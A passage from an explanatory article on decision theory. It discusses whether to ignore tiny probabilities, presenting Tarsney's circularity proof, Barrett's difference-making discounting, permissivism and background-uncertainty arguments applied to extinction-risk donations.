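In the second table, both options have about an even chance of a million points. The sure gain adds one point whatever happens, while the long shot raises the chance of the million by two in a million. Anyone who thinks it fanatical to give up the sure point in the first table will probably think the same about the second.

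Voting has the same structure as the second table. A voter's candidate usually has an ordinary chance of winning without their vote, and the vote raises that chance slightly. Someone who stays home to watch television gets a pleasant hour whoever wins. Efforts to prevent human extinction are similar, because humanity might survive without a given donation and might go extinct despite it.

Tail discounting treats the two tables differently. With a threshold of 0.01%, the government ignores the payoff of a million in the first table and takes the sure gain. In the second table, no payoff is improbable enough to ignore, so the government takes the long shot, as it would if it maximised expected value. Likewise, if the risk of extinction is 5%, a donor who uses tail discounting still values Bostrom's reduction of one in a hundred million in that risk at a hundred million lives.

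Bounded utility doesn't rule out such choices either. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, and survival leads to a future with a utility of almost 100, the maximum. A donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or lower a 5% risk of extinction by one in ten million. If humanity survives, 1,000 more lives add practically nothing because utility is already so close to the maximum. If humanity dies out, suppose those lives add 0.00001 points.

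Value of saving 1,000 people = 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.0000005

Value of the cut in risk = 0.0000001 × 100 = 0.00001

The cut in risk is worth twenty times as much. The ceiling limits the value of a good future, but it also shrinks the value of the 1,000 lives if the future goes well.

Barrett prefers a rule called *difference-making discounting*. The donor first subtracts what would have happened anyway in each scenario, then ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. If a donation has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing extinction and otherwise changes nothing, the donor may ignore that chance, whether the existing risk of extinction is 5% or 50%.

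Ignoring very small probabilities matches many people's intuitions about long shots, but it causes trouble for groups. For example, 10,000 researchers might together be able to lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, an average reduction of 1 in a million each. If each of them ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000 of making a difference, none will join, and the risk will stay at 5%. They could avoid this by considering the group's combined effect, but then someone has to decide which group each person belongs to.

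The rule also assumes that most actions leave the distant future unchanged. Tarsney notes that history may be so sensitive to small events that almost any choice has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and a nearly equal chance of preventing one. A donor would then very likely make an enormous difference, for better or worse, so there would be no tiny probability to ignore.

### Why a stricter rule runs in a circle

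Tarsney proves that any rule leads to circular preferences if it always favors a sure gain over a small enough difference in probability, however much is at stake.

To see why, suppose the rule treats a 25% chance as small. If there are four equally likely scenarios, it then recommends adding 1 point in every scenario over avoiding a loss of any size in one of them. The government starts with 10 points in each scenario. At every step, it adds 1 point to every scenario and takes 4 from one.

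| Step | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the rule, every row is better than the row above it. But the last row is the same as the first, so four changes that the rule counts as improvements have left the government where it started. If each change took away 5 points instead of 4, the government would finish with 9 in every scenario, which is less than it started with.

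The same proof works for any threshold. With n equally likely scenarios, the government takes n steps. Each step adds 1 point to every scenario and takes n points from one scenario, a different one each time. Each scenario gains n points and loses n points in total, so it ends where it started. If the rule treats one in a million as a small probability, a million scenarios are enough to produce the cycle.

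The proof otherwise assumes only that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that any outcome could be at least slightly better. A defender of the rule could deny the last assumption by saying, for example, that nothing is better than a trillion long and happy lives. Tarsney finds this implausible, because saving one more life would still seem to make the world better.

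Someone could also accept the circle. If a person ignores only differences below one in 10^15, any circle might need at least 10^15 steps, so nobody could exploit them in practice. But under the rule, the last step would still be as good a trade as the first.

Barrett's preferred rule has a much shorter circle of trades when the threshold is high. Suppose a player who ignores 5% chances starts with a guaranteed $1 million. They pay to swap it for a 95% chance of the million plus a guaranteed $50, and then pay to swap that for a 90% chance plus a guaranteed $100. Each swap lowers the chance of the million by five percentage points, which the player ignores. But swapping back would raise it by ten points, which they can't ignore, so they pay to return to the guaranteed million.

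Pietro Cibinel presents a related dilemma for people who ignore improbable outcomes. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, so these people need a way to decide which outcomes still count. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either leads to fanatical choices of its own or makes preferences cyclic.

### Permitting both attitudes

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should accept that rationality allows a range of attitudes, a view he calls *permissivism*, rather than adopt the opposite requirement. Under his version, someone may lack a preference between a sure gain and a long shot without judging them equally good.

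This could lead to the same trap as before if the person moved from one row to the next until they were worse off. Tarsney's remedy is to treat each choice as a commitment, which lets them favour sure gains for a long time but not through the whole cycle. In the version of the example that takes away 5 points at each step, someone starts with 10 points everywhere, accepts three trades and reaches 8, 8, 8 and 13. By choosing each row over the one before, they have committed to ranking this row at least as high as the start. They refuse the fourth trade because it would leave them with 9 everywhere, which is worse than the start.

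In later work, Tarsney also sets limits in the other direction. People are permitted to maximise expected value in ordinary long shots, but not to prefer a St Petersburg game to every prize it could pay. They may still use a bounded utility function, even one with a very high ceiling.

Permissivism avoids the worst results of both sides, but it gives a government less guidance. Two ministers could agree on every probability and payoff, disagree about Jackpot, and both be rational. They would then need to settle the matter politically or find another reason to favour one choice.

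### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney offers such a reason. Uncertainty about things a choice can't affect, which Tarsney calls *background uncertainty*, can make a long shot stochastically dominate a safe option, as in Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley. Wilkinson uses this to defend fanaticism, but Tarsney uses it to defend expected value only up to a point.

A table from Barrett's paper shows how this works, using five equally likely scenarios. The numbers are lives.

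| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot and elsewhere | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure gain and elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The long shot doesn't dominate if the lives elsewhere are left out, because it is less likely than the sure gain to save at least one person. When those lives are counted, the total is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000 with the long shot and 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with the sure gain. The long shot then dominates, because it is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to exceed 5.

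In this small example, the lives elsewhere have to be correlated with the long shot's success, but they don't if the background uncertainty is wide enough. Tarsney proves that any option with a higher expected value than its rival stochastically dominates it once there is enough background uncertainty of a suitable kind. He also proves that, for any given amount of background uncertainty, an option can't dominate if its advantage depends on small enough probabilities of extreme payoffs.

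For a long shot with an enormous prize, the approximate condition is

p > s / R

Here p is the probability that the long shot succeeds, s is the sure gain, and R is the spread of the background uncertainty (the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles). If R is a trillion lives, a long shot dominates saving one life for certain when p is above about one in a trillion.

Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, roughly GiveWell's January 2025 estimate of what its most cost-effective programme needed to save a life. One optimistic estimate is that $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At that rate, $3,500 lowers it by 3.5 in ten billion. If survival has a 1% chance of leading to an astronomically good future, the donation has about a 3.5-in-a-trillion chance of producing that future. The donation therefore dominates saving one life if R is above about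 290 billion lives. A more pessimistic estimate of what the money could achieve raises that threshold to about 700 trillion.

According to Tarsney, uncertainty about past human lives alone gives a spread of at least billions, and counting animals makes it much larger. He thinks donations to reduce extinction risk very likely pass the test. This result depends heavily on rough estimates, as the gap between 290 billion and 700 trillion shows, and a donor who gives animals no weight could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

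The argument doesn't support every gamble that maximizes expected value. Suppose someone might be carrying a new and deadly germ without symptoms, and staying at home for a year has a one-in-10^20 chance of saving humanity. With 10^52 future lives at stake, staying in has the higher expected value. But if they lose a hundredth of a life's value by staying in, and R is a trillion lives, the chance would have to be above one in 10^14 for staying in to dominate, so they may go out.

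Someone could reject the argument's assumption that everyone's welfare counts equally and should be added up, wherever and whenever they live. A government that cares mainly about its own citizens has much less background uncertainty. The argument also assumes that people should care about the world's total welfare rather than the difference they make, which Barrett denies. His rule sometimes violates stochastic dominance, but he accepts this rather than let the welfare of ancient Egyptians affect where to donate.

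The background uncertainty must also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values can't be too rare. Very heavy tails, however, can leave a distribution with no defined average. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence may support such a distribution for humanity's future. Expected value alone would then imply that no real option is ever better than another. Stochastic dominance can still rank some options, because it compares their chances of reaching each total rather than their averages.

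Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, reaches a similar practical conclusion without using background uncertainty. He argues that when people consider a choice as part of a whole series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value every time. Like other appeals to the long run, his argument is less persuasive for gambles with so small a chance of winning that even a long series will probably contain no win.

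Kosonen illustrates this with a story in which Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads brings an unimaginably large number of happy worlds, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in 20 million tosses, over a billion years, is tiny. Accepting every toss maximises expected value, even though it will almost certainly turn out worse than refusing every toss.

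Tarsney's argument also assumes that people can give a precise probability to every possibility that matters. Under deep uncertainty they can't, and the condition p > s / R may then give no clear answer. If advisers' estimates of p run from one in a quadrillion to one in a billion, and R is a trillion lives, the long shot dominates saving one life if p is at the top of that range but not if it is at the bottom.
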